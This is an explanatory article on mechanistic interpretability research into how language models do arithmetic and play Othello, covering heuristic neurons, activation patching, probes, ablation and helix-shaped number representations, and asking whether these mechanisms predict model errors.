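# Heuristic mechanisms in language-model arithmetic and board-game play, and whether they predict errors

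## What is a bag of heuristics, and what is it contrasted with?

A bag of heuristics is an unordered collection of simple rules inside a neural network that together produce its answer to a task. Each rule responds to one pattern in the input and pushes the output towards answers that fit the pattern, but no rule determines the answer alone. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase to describe how language models do arithmetic, and other researchers have used it for a small model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. A bag of heuristics is usually contrasted with a stored table of answers and with a succinct algorithm, a procedure with a short description that gives the right answer for every input.

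A model that gets a task right through many narrow rules presumably fails where no rule applies or where the rules conflict, and someone who had found the rules might be able to identify those places in advance. Theorems about broadly competent agents give a weaker prediction, that an agent without an accurate model of its world must fail somewhere. The central question here is whether the mechanisms researchers have found inside models let us predict more precisely where those models will fail.

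### From tokens to a prediction

The models are transformers, which take a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers or, for Othello, moves) and give every possible next token a score. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta used in the arithmetic research, has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000. The prompt "47 + 38 =" is therefore four tokens, and 47 is one token rather than a 4 followed by a 7.

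Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the process by following one token through the network. The network first converts the token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at the token's position, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. The attention part copies information between positions, always from earlier tokens to later ones; without it, the prediction made at the "=" sign could not depend on 47 or 38. The feed-forward part, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research, write a layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

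h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream on entering the layer and h″ is the stream on leaving it. Layers only add to the stream, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the attention and feed-forward parts contributed. At the last position, the network compares this final vector with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison produces that token's raw score, called its logit. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities, and a lead of 2 in logits makes one token about seven times as probable as another.

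The feed-forward part consists of thousands of neurons. A neuron is a pattern detector with a fixed output direction. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, which gives its activation, a measure of how strongly the current input matches the neuron's pattern. It then adds its own output vector to the stream, scaled by the activation. For a layer with activations a₁, a₂, … and output vectors v₁, v₂, …, the whole contribution (leaving out a constant) is:

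MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

A neuron's output vector stays the same while its activation varies with the input. Logits depend almost linearly on the final stream, so a neuron's direct effect on a token's logit is its activation multiplied by a number that is the same for every input, apart from an overall rescaling of the stream. For example, one neuron might slightly raise the logits of all even numbers whenever both operands are even. These direct effects add up in any order, which is why "bag" is a reasonable word for them. A neuron can also act indirectly, by changing the stream that later layers take as input.

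In an arithmetic study, a label such as "the even-number neuron" describes what the neuron does on arithmetic prompts, and the same neuron may do something quite different in a paragraph about cooking. Barez and colleagues describe many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts and influence behaviour connected with each. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the leading explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, by using directions that overlap slightly.

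### Three ways to add 47 and 38

A system could add two-digit numbers by storing the sum of each of the 8,100 ordered pairs and looking it up. Such a table is right wherever it has an entry, but the entry for 47 + 38 doesn't help with 47 + 39.

The column method that children learn is a succinct algorithm. To add 47 and 38, a child adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8. The same few steps work for numbers of any length. If an algorithm contains a mistake, its errors follow from that mistake. For example, a version that never carried would give wrong answers to exactly the 3,645 two-digit sums that need a carry.

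A bag of heuristics works differently from both. The forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, which argues for treating heuristics as the basic unit of analysis, defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function that the network learned from training data. For example, a hypothetical model could have four heuristics that respond to 47 + 38, each adding 1 to the logit of every answer that fits it.

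| Pattern in the input, and the answers it raises | 75 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operand odd, one even: odd answers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Units digits 7 and 8: answers ending in 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One operand in the 40s, one in the 30s: 70 to 88 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First operand at least 45, second at least 35: 80 and above | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

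No rule contains the answer 85 or does any addition. The bag produces 85 because it is the only number that fits all four patterns. Suppose the bag also has a similar rule for units digits 7 and 4, which raises the score of answers ending in 1, and the problem is 47 + 34. The rule in the bottom row doesn't apply, because 34 is below 35, so 71 and 81 tie on three points each. Anyone with the full list of rules could have predicted the tie and the likely wrong answer, 71, which is off by ten. A real network is much messier than this example, with thousands of neurons, activations that vary in degree and patterns with imprecise boundaries.

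The boundary between a bag and an algorithm is also less clear than the example suggests. A bag of 262 rules would get every two-digit sum right, with 100 rules for the pairs of units digits and 162 for the pairs of tens digits with and without a carry. It still could not add three-digit numbers. It is disputed whether a bag that complete differs in kind from an algorithm, and even *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* concedes that almost anything can be broken down into heuristics if the bag can be infinitely large.

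### Probes, patching and ablation

Researchers use three tools to find out which of these a real model contains. One is a linear probe, which tests whether information is present. For example, to test whether the residual stream at the "=" sign already carries the answer to a sum halfway through the network, researchers run the model on many sums, record the stream at that layer, and fit a set of weights that predicts the correct answer from each recording. They then measure the probe's accuracy on sums not used in the fitting.

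High probe accuracy shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe may pick up something merely correlated with the property of interest. A more flexible probe may also compute the property itself. For example, a classifier that can extract both operands might learn to add them. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and testing the same probe with random labels or on an untrained network. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that the probe cannot extract.

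To show that a model uses information, researchers have to intervene on the model's computation. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these methods to non-experts, presents activation patching as three runs of a model. In one run the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and in another it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The last run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the experimenter replaces one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the rest of the network uses it.

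Patching detects only the difference between the chosen prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, which would locate where the model stores the language of the sentence and might not affect its recall of landmarks. Inserting activations from a successful run into a failing one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the original activations were necessary. The two tests can give different results, because damaging one of two components changes nothing if the other is enough on its own, and restoring one changes nothing if the task needs both. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises the common slip from "changing this component changes the output" to "this component is the mechanism",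 when another pathway might have worked just as well.

Ablation means setting a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and seeing what the model then does worse. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation, but in most situations they prefer patching to either. Ablation disturbs everything the component contributes to, and it tends to push the network further from its normal states than patching does.

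Overlapping heuristics make ablation results harder to interpret. Without the odd-and-even rule, 85 still wins in the table above, with three points against two for each rival shown. Accuracy would therefore not change, even though the rule contributes to the answer. The logits do show the contribution, because the lead of 85 over 84 falls from 2 to 1. For this kind of reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring logit differences when exploring a mechanism. Real networks are harder still to interpret, because backup components sometimes become active when an experimenter disables the usual ones.

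Researchers also use ablation on a larger scale to test a proposed circuit, a subset of the model's components that accounts for its behaviour on a task. They ablate everything outside the subset and check how much of the behaviour remains. A good score holds only for the kind of prompts tested. This makes it harder to predict errors from a circuit, because researchers often begin their search with prompts the model answers correctly. Nikankin and colleagues, for instance, use only sums that the model completes correctly to find their circuit.

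### Othello, and two senses of "world model"

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Under World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black moves first, and every move must outflank at least one opposing disc. A player outflanks discs by placing a new disc so that an unbroken straight line of opposing discs lies between it and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips every outflanked disc. A player with no such move misses a turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

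An Othello game starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on E4 and D5. Suppose Black opens at C4. The white disc on D4 is now between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black. White replies at C3, and D4 turns white again because it lies on the diagonal between C3 and the white disc on E5. The written record of these moves is "C4, C3". It doesn't include D4, although the disc there changed colour twice and White's reply was legal only because of the first change.

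In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, to predict a legal next move using only sequences of moves, with no information about the board or the rules. They trained a synthetic version on random legal games and a championship version on tournament games, but neither was trained to win.

Arithmetic and Othello suit this research because researchers can always compute the correct answer and the true board state. A calculator gives the answer to any sum, and a short program can replay any list of moves and report the occupant of every square and all the legal moves. Researchers can therefore label as many activations as a probe needs and identify every wrong number or illegal move without a judgement call. They can do neither for most of what language models write. It is also not obvious in advance what method a model will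 use for either task. Nikankin and colleagues chose arithmetic because a model could in principle solve it from memory or with an algorithm, and Li and colleagues chose Othello partly because it has far too many possible games for a model to memorise.

The phrase "world model" has two meanings in this literature. Li and colleagues introduce it broadly, as an understandable model of the process that produces the data. For Othello, they take the "world" to be the current board position, so in the Othello studies a world model is a representation of what is on each square (D4 is black, C3 is empty). Evidence for one has to combine a probe with an intervention. Li and colleagues adjust the activations until the probe's output for one square changes, then check whether the predicted moves become those that are legal on the altered board.

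In the theorems about competent agents, a world model is an accurate estimate of how actions change states. In Othello, it would include the fact that D4 turns white if White now plays C3. A representation of the current position need not include such facts. A photograph of a game, for example, shows the position but not what a move would change. A language model that keeps its board up to date must have some way of applying the moves already played, but that could be a set of rules that works in common positions and fails in rare ones. A board that researchers can read and edit inside Othello-GPT is therefore not by itself a world model in the theorems' sense.

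## How do heuristic neurons produce an arithmetic answer?

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, roughly located where language models do arithmetic by patching whole attention and feed-forward blocks in four models, chiefly GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They found that attention carries information about the operands and the operator to the last token of the question. Feed-forward layers in the middle and later part of the network then add information about the answer. To separate operands from answers, they also patched between questions with different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The feed-forward layers around layer 20 lost most of their effect in this test, which suggests that they contribute the answer. Stolfo and colleagues did not work out how those layers compute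 the answer from the operands.

Nikankin and colleagues took up that question in a 2025 ICLR conference paper. They studied GPT-J again, along with Llama3-8B, the larger Llama3-70B, and Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training. Each prompt has four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", with operands from 0 to 300 and a result that fits in one token. Division ignores remainders, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. Llama3-8B answers 95% of these problems correctly, and most of the detailed results concern it. Pythia-6.9B answers 43% correctly and GPT-J 37%. Division inflates both scores because half of the valid division problems have the answer 0. Pythia-6.9B answers only 4% of subtraction problems correctly.

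### Finding the circuit

The search began with activation patching. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", with the answer r = 158, the researchers picked a random second prompt such as "21 + 17 =", with the answer r′ = 38. They patched activations from the second prompt into the first, one component at a time, and computed each component's effect with a formula from Stolfo and colleagues:

E = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

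P is a token's probability before the patch and P\* is its probability after. Suppose a patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The first fraction is then 2, the second is 1, and the effect is 1.5. A component that isn't involved in the calculation scores about 0. Relative changes can exaggerate small changes in probability (going from 0.01 to 0.03 counts as much as going from 0.3 to 0.9), but the same components ranked highest when the researchers used logits instead.

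The effects, averaged over 100 prompts per operator, show a simple route through Llama3-8B. The first feed-forward layer processes each number separately and adds features to it. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, another to numbers that end in 8, and another to numbers near 17 or 170. A few attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part, then copy information to the "=" sign. Addition, subtraction and division need only six heads each, while multiplication needs 20. Three heads are used for all four operators. One copies the first operand, one the operator and one the second operand. Nikankin and colleagues blocked any earlier flow of information into the positions these three heads read from, and performance did not change. Each head therefore copies information about a single token, not a partly finished calculation. Feed-forward layers in the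 second half of the network then compute the answer at the "=" sign.

To check that this circuit c is enough, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activations and measured its faithfulness:

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. M is the intact model, for which NL is always 1 because the researchers used only prompts that the model answers correctly. ∅ is the model with every component's output replaced by its average. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than ∅ and 1 if it does as well as M. The average score across the four operators was 0.96, with multiplication lowest at 0.90.

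A faithfulness of 96% shows that the circuit keeps the correct answer close to the top of the ranking, but its accuracy can be lower. For example, if the circuit gave the correct answer, 158, a logit of 19 and gave 168 a logit of 20, NL would be 0.95 and the circuit's answer would be wrong. The ablation experiments described below provide the evidence about accuracy.

To find where the answer appears, Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer and token position to choose the right answer from 1,000 candidates. The probes succeeded only at the "=" sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. The answer also becomes readable around the middle of the other three models. Since the circuit consists mostly of feed-forward layers from that point on, the researchers concluded that those layers write the answer into the residual stream.

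### From layers to neurons

The researchers repeated the patching one neuron at a time and found that very few of the roughly 14,000 neurons in each feed-forward layer of Llama3-8B had a noticeable effect. For each operator, they kept the 200 strongest neurons in each of the last 16 layers, or 3,200 in all, and set the other neurons in those layers to their average activations. The kept neurons, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, were enough for high faithfulness. The rest of the circuit stayed in place during this test, so these neurons suffice for the last stage of the calculation but not for arithmetic as a whole. On average, the sets for two operators share 54% of their combined neurons, so the researchers treated each operator as having its own circuit.

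In a follow-up on addition, *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used fewer neurons and measured accuracy directly. They ranked the neurons of Llama3-8B by the same patching effect and set the top 320 to zero. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 0.3%. Setting 320 random neurons to zero instead left accuracy at 92.1%. Random neurons are a weak comparison because most neurons hardly affect arithmetic, but a fall to almost nothing leaves little doubt that addition depends on the top 320.

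Many researchers doubt that single neurons are the right unit of analysis, because a network may spread one feature over several neurons. They often prefer features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to split activations into more interpretable pieces. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on subject-verb agreement and found that circuits built from neurons were as small and faithful as those built from autoencoder features. They also used a different method to trace addition in a later Llama model, and found neurons that track the tens digit of the sum. Automatic descriptions of those neurons, based on ordinary text, mention page ranges, years and films, so the neurons presumably also have uses outside arithmetic.

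### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues plotted individual neurons' activations for every pair of operands, with one operand on each axis. Many plots show a clear shape, such as a diagonal band where the difference between the operands lies in a certain interval. To see which numbers' scores a neuron raises, the researchers then compared its output vector with the vector for each number token, as the network does at its last step. One neuron in the last layer activates for sums around 250, and the ten numbers whose scores it raises most are 250 to 259.

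From such plots they drew up five types of heuristic. The examples are real neurons in Llama3-8B.

| Type | What sets the neuron off | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A value lies in an interval | Addition: the sum is between 240 and 270 |
| Remainder | A value leaves a certain remainder | Subtraction: the result is a multiple of 8; raises 192, 384 and 288 |
| Digit pattern | A value has certain digits in certain places | Addition: the tens digit of the sum is 6; raises 164, 163 and 464 |
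| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | Subtraction: raises 0 |
| Multiple results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers | Division: the answer is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

In the range, remainder and digit-pattern types, the value can be an operand or the result. The multiple-results type exists only for division.

The paper also distinguishes direct from indirect heuristics. A direct heuristic depends on both operands, and its output vector promotes numbers that could be the answer. An indirect heuristic usually depends on one operand. For example, one of the neurons active on "226 − 68 =" responds when the second operand leaves a remainder between 5 and 25 when divided by 50, and 68 leaves 18. The numbers an indirect heuristic promotes often look meaningless as answers. A division neuron that fires when the first operand ends in 50 promotes 568, 316 and 773 most, although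 no quotient in the study can exceed 300. Such a neuron can help only by supplying information to neurons in later layers. The word "bag", which implies no order, therefore fits the direct heuristics better than the whole mechanism, because an indirect heuristic has to come before the neurons that use it.

With 3,200 neurons for each operator, labelling by eye was out of the question, so the researchers automated it. For a given neuron and a given rule, the procedure runs as follows:

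1. Record the neuron's activation on every problem. If the rule is a direct heuristic, multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to that problem's correct answer.
2. Count the problems that satisfy the rule, and call this number k.
3. Take the k problems with the highest values from step 1 and find the share that satisfy the rule.
4. If the share reaches the threshold of 0.6, give the neuron that label.

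Of the 45,451 valid subtraction problems, 4,216 satisfy the rule "the result is between 150 and 180". A neuron gets this label if at least 2,530 of the 4,216 problems that activate it most strongly satisfy the rule, which is a score of 0.6. A neuron whose activation was unrelated to the rule would score about 0.09, so 0.6 is a demanding threshold. It is much less demanding for "the first operand is even", because half of all problems satisfy that rule and an unrelated neuron would score 0.5. The researchers had no independent list of correct labels for calibration, and they chose 0.6 by inspecting the mistakes at different thresholds.

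The procedure gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons, and a neuron could receive several. That figure depends a good deal on which rules are on the list. Du and colleagues applied the same matching procedure to their 320 addition neurons, with rules only for the ones, tens and hundreds digits of the result, and labelled 66. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) used the fuller list and labelled 594 of the 784 addition neurons that Llama-3-8B shares across sums, word problems and code. Most of the important neurons seem to follow some recognisable pattern, but a longer list also gives each neuron more chances to match a rule.

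### 226 − 68 as a sum of votes

A simplified version of "226 − 68 =" shows how such loose patterns can produce an exact answer. Suppose only three direct heuristics are active, and each adds one vote to every number that fits it. One fits numbers from 150 to 180, another fits numbers ending in 8, and the third fits numbers from 140 to 165. Only 158, the correct answer, gets all three votes. The first two heuristics correspond to real neurons that fire on this prompt, but the third heuristic and the equal votes are made up for the illustration.

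| Heuristic | Numbers that fit this heuristic and those above it |
|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers, from 150 to 180 |
| Result ends in 8 | 158, 168 and 178 |
| Result between 140 and 165 | 158 |

The number 158 gets three votes. Several numbers get two. Of these, 168 and 178 fall outside the lower range, 148 falls outside the higher range, and the other numbers from 150 to 165 have the wrong last digit. All remaining numbers get one vote or none.

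The example doesn't explain how a neuron comes to respond to the result. Responding to a range of results is fairly easy to explain. If the residual stream contains the rough size of each operand, a neuron can weight one positively and the other negatively and respond to the difference. Responding to a last digit of 8 is harder to explain, because 158 and 159 are almost the same size but only 158 should activate the neuron. Some earlier step must have put the operands into a form that makes last digits easy to combine. The labels describe when neurons fire, so they would be equally accurate whether that earlier step used many special cases or a systematic method.

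### Removing the heuristics

The evidence so far indicates that the neurons matter and that most of them follow patterns. Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to test whether the neurons matter because of those patterns.

In one experiment, researchers removed one heuristic at a time. For each, they took 100 correctly answered prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not, set every neuron labelled with that heuristic to zero, and measured accuracy again. For most heuristics, accuracy fell more on the prompts that fit than on those that did not. On the prompts that fit, it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

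That leaves about two-thirds of the answers intact. The researchers give two reasons why the effect isn't larger. Some neurons are unreliable and sometimes fail to activate on prompts that fit their rule, so removing them changes nothing on those prompts. Each prompt also draws on several unrelated heuristics, so the correct answer can lose the support of one and still score highest, as 85 did without the odd-and-even rule.

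The other experiment removed several heuristics at once. For each prompt, the researchers listed the heuristics that should apply given the operands and the correct answer. They then zeroed the neurons that best matched those heuristics and checked whether the model's answer changed. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when they zeroed the matching neurons, and the effect was stronger in Llama3-70B than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. I find this the more convincing of the two experiments because the labels alone determined which neurons to remove for each prompt.

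Both experiments show only that accuracy falls. Du and colleagues instead tried to produce a particular wrong answer, such as 137 for 120 + 16. They trained a linear classifier to recognise each digit of the result from the activations of their 320 neurons, and used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To change a final 6 into a final 7, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and set the top 50 for 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7. Across all pairs of digits, this worked 81% of the time for the ones digit and 68% for the tens digit. For the hundreds digit it worked only 39% of the time, even with the top 100 neurons. The ones-digit rate was lower in other models, at 49% in Llama3.2-3B and 42% in Llama3-70B.

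Success also depended on the digits involved. Changing a final 0 into a 2 worked 95% of the time, but changing it into a 4 worked only 30% of the time. If each of the ten digits had its own independent set of neurons, it would not be obvious why nearby digits are easier to swap. Du and colleagues suspect the cause is how the model represents numbers.

The ablations also don't settle whether the heuristics are the whole method or parts of a more orderly one. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that some heuristic neurons are parts of circuits that each handle one digit position. On this view, a neuron for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 belongs to the units circuit, since such results always end in 4 or 9, and a neuron for results from 200 to 290 belongs to the circuits for higher digits. The only support so far is a small qualitative study, which the paper calls preliminary.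 But the ablation results fit this account as well as they fit a bag of heuristics, because removing parts of a digit-by-digit procedure would also hurt performance most on the matching prompts.

### Heuristics during training

A model might first learn one method and later replace it with another. Nikankin and colleagues looked for signs of this in 13 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B, taken every 10,000 training steps from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000.

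The heuristics built up gradually, with more of the final heuristic neurons already having their final label at later snapshots. Earlier snapshots also contained heuristic neurons that did not last, so the researchers measured faithfulness twice at each snapshot, once with all the heuristic neurons present and once with only those that lasted to the end. The lasting neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. The researchers also repeated the prompt-by-prompt ablation at each snapshot. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero every time, while removing random heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

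This is good evidence that no separate method accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance at any of these points. It doesn't cover the first 23,000 steps, because the researchers started with the earliest snapshot that was reasonably good at arithmetic. The model could have gone through a different phase before then, while it was learning to calculate. Pythia-6.9B is also weak at arithmetic even at the end of training, and a model that had learned to subtract reliably might have developed differently.

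### Limits of the design

The researchers used only correctly answered prompts to find the circuit, so the top 200 neurons could easily exclude one that mainly pushes towards wrong answers on difficult problems. The probes and ablations also used only correctly answered prompts. The paper compares right and wrong answers only in a separate analysis of 50 prompts of each kind.

People also chose the categories, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they may have imposed human ideas on the model. The 9% of neurons without a label have irregular patterns that may follow rules nobody has thought of. The labelled neurons fit their rules only approximately, because the procedure tests a limited set of intervals. For example, a neuron that fires for operands from 105 to 205 gets the label "100 to 200". That label is accurate enough for an ablation experiment, but a boundary that is off by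 five could matter a great deal when predicting whether the model will get a particular sum wrong.

Every number in the study is a single token, so Llama3-8B has to learn during training which digits 226 contains, whereas the column method starts with separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues and Du and colleagues both warn that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently. The single-token restriction also keeps the problems small, with operands up to 300 and answers up to 1,000 in the Llama models and 520 in the other two. The experiments therefore did not include much longer numbers, where a bag of heuristics should differ most clearly from a general method of addition.

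## Do the number representations amount to an algorithm after all?

Several research groups think a language model represents each number as a position on each of several circles and adds by combining positions. This would explain what form the operands take when neurons combine their last digits, which the list of heuristics leaves open. It would also be one regular method for all pairs of operands, and the heuristic neurons might be parts of it.

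### Numbers as positions on circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With a short instruction in the prompt, the models get 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of these sums right.

Kantamneni and Tegmark first ran GPT-J on single numbers from 0 to 360 and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves that repeat at different intervals, showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Another part of the activation grows steadily from 0 to 99 and then jumps at 100, which is why they used only two-digit operands.

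A wave with period T corresponds to a circle that the numbers go round once every T steps. The position of a on that circle has two coordinates:

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 47 share one point. On the circle with T = 100, 47 has a point to itself among the two-digit numbers, but 46 and 48 are very close by. The proposed code for a number combines four circles with a straight line:

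helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The bracket holds nine values, and C is a matrix of fitted weights that turns them into a vector in the residual stream. One circle plus a line traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The paper also uses the name for the version with four circles. The longest period was set to 100 partly on the assumption that a model would use base ten.

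To test whether GPT-J uses this code, the researchers patched it into the model. For example, they could run the model on 12 + 38, replace the activation at the first number's token with the fitted helix for 47, and measure how much the logit of 85 rises. For comparison, they inserted the real activation for 47, its nine leading principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), the circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table shows each substitute's effect at its best layer, as a percentage of the real activation's effect, for addition and five other tasks. A figure above 100% means the substitute raised the right answer's logit more than the real activation did.

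| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring remainders | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| x − a = 0, find x | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix restored 86% of the effect of the real activation. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fitting, and one fitted to shuffled numbers had no causal effect. Removing the helix directions from the stream hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses information in the circles to add.

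The helix does less well on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the small equation, where the principal components do better. The equation is the most surprising case, because its answer is just *a*. The nine values evidently leave out some of the activation's information about which number it represents, and the irregular heuristic neurons could be using that information.

### Adding by rotation

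Adding a number on a circle means turning by that many steps. On the circle with T = 10, each step is 36 degrees, and 47 + 38 is a turn of 47 steps from zero followed by another 38. Ten steps make a full turn, so only the 7 and the 8 affect where you end up.

A model that stores coordinates instead of angles could get the same result from the angle-addition identities:

cos(2π(a + b)/T) = cos(2πa/T) cos(2πb/T) − sin(2πa/T) sin(2πb/T)

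sin(2π(a + b)/T) = sin(2πa/T) cos(2πb/T) + cos(2πa/T) sin(2πb/T)

With T = 10, the number 47 sits at 252 degrees and has the coordinates (−0.309, −0.951). The number 38 sits at 288 degrees and has the coordinates (0.309, −0.951). The identities give:

cosine: (−0.309)(0.309) − (−0.951)(−0.951) = −0.095 − 0.905 = −1

sine: (−0.951)(0.309) + (−0.309)(−0.951) = −0.294 + 0.294 = 0

The point (−1, 0) is at 180 degrees, or five steps, so the sum ends in 5. The same two formulas work for any a, b and period.

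To turn the new code into an answer, the model can compare it with the code of each candidate c. On one circle, multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products gives cos(2π(a + b − c)/T), which is 1 if c is at the same point as the sum and lower otherwise. This is the kind of comparison a transformer makes anyway when it scores its vocabulary. If all four circles had equal weight, the scores for 47 + 38 would be:

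| Period | 75 | 84 | 85 | 95 | 185 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Total | 3.81 | 1.12 | 4 | 3.81 | 4 |

The short periods separate 85 from 84 by a wide margin, but 75 and 95 score almost as high as 85. With a little noise in the scores, an error of ten would be much more likely than an error of one. The circles cannot separate 85 from 185, because every period divides 100. Something else has to distinguish them, such as the linear part of the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a wave with period 200 in the effects of many neurons on the logits, and suggest that it may separate sums below 100 from those above.

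A model could in principle add using the line without the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number codes and got a nearly perfect fit (R² = 0.997). But for sums with answers below 100, adding positions on that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Small deviations spoil the result because neighbouring numbers are very close together on the line, whereas they are far apart on the short circles.

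Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method of rotating by a and then by b the "Clock" algorithm. They divide GPT-J's version into four stages:

1. The model codes a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both codes to the last token.
3. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the code for a + b.
4. Feed-forward layers 19 to 27 read that code and raise the logits of matching answers.

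Patching experiments support this order. At some layers, replacing the activation at the last token with the nine-value helix for a + b works better than replacing it with 27 principal components. Layers 14 to 18 affect the logits mainly through later layers, while layers from 19 onward affect them more directly. The researchers also selected the most important 1% of neurons (4,587) and described the input to each as a sum of waves in a, b and a + b. When these formulas replaced the neurons' real inputs, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

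The evidence is weakest for the third stage. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the angle-addition identities, but they could not isolate that calculation. They show that representations of a and b enter layers 14 to 18 and that a representation of a + b comes out. A large set of local rules could produce the same output if it covered enough cases. The evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for a + b has less causal effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method, partly because Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama3-8B with activation patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

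### A rough size and an exact last digit

Earlier work on a different model found a similar split between long and short periods. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, to 99.74% accuracy on sums of numbers up to 260. They converted the residual stream into a prediction at every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the prediction was seldom exactly right but often within 10 of the answer, and later layers corrected the remaining error.

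For "Put together 15 and 93", some components raise the logits of all numbers near 108, which Zhou and colleagues call approximation. The feed-forward part of layer 33 raises the logits of even numbers, and other components raise those of numbers with the right remainder after division by 10. Zhou and colleagues call these contributions classification. Approximation uses long waves, while classification uses short ones. In this example, the five strongest waves in the final logits are enough to put the highest peak at 108.

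The researchers tested the split by removing long waves from the attention outputs or short waves from the feed-forward outputs, and accuracy did not suffer. They concluded that feed-forward layers mostly supply the size and attention layers mostly supply the remainders. This doesn't match GPT-J, where feed-forward layers build the code for the sum with all its periods. Either the models differ or fine-tuning changed how GPT-2-XL adds, so the two studies agree on the features but not on which parts of the network use them.

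Zhou and colleagues also trained the same network from scratch on addition, and it used only long waves and was less accurate. When they gave the untrained network a pre-trained model's number vectors, it learned to add perfectly. The short waves in this model therefore seem to come from learning how people use numbers in ordinary text.

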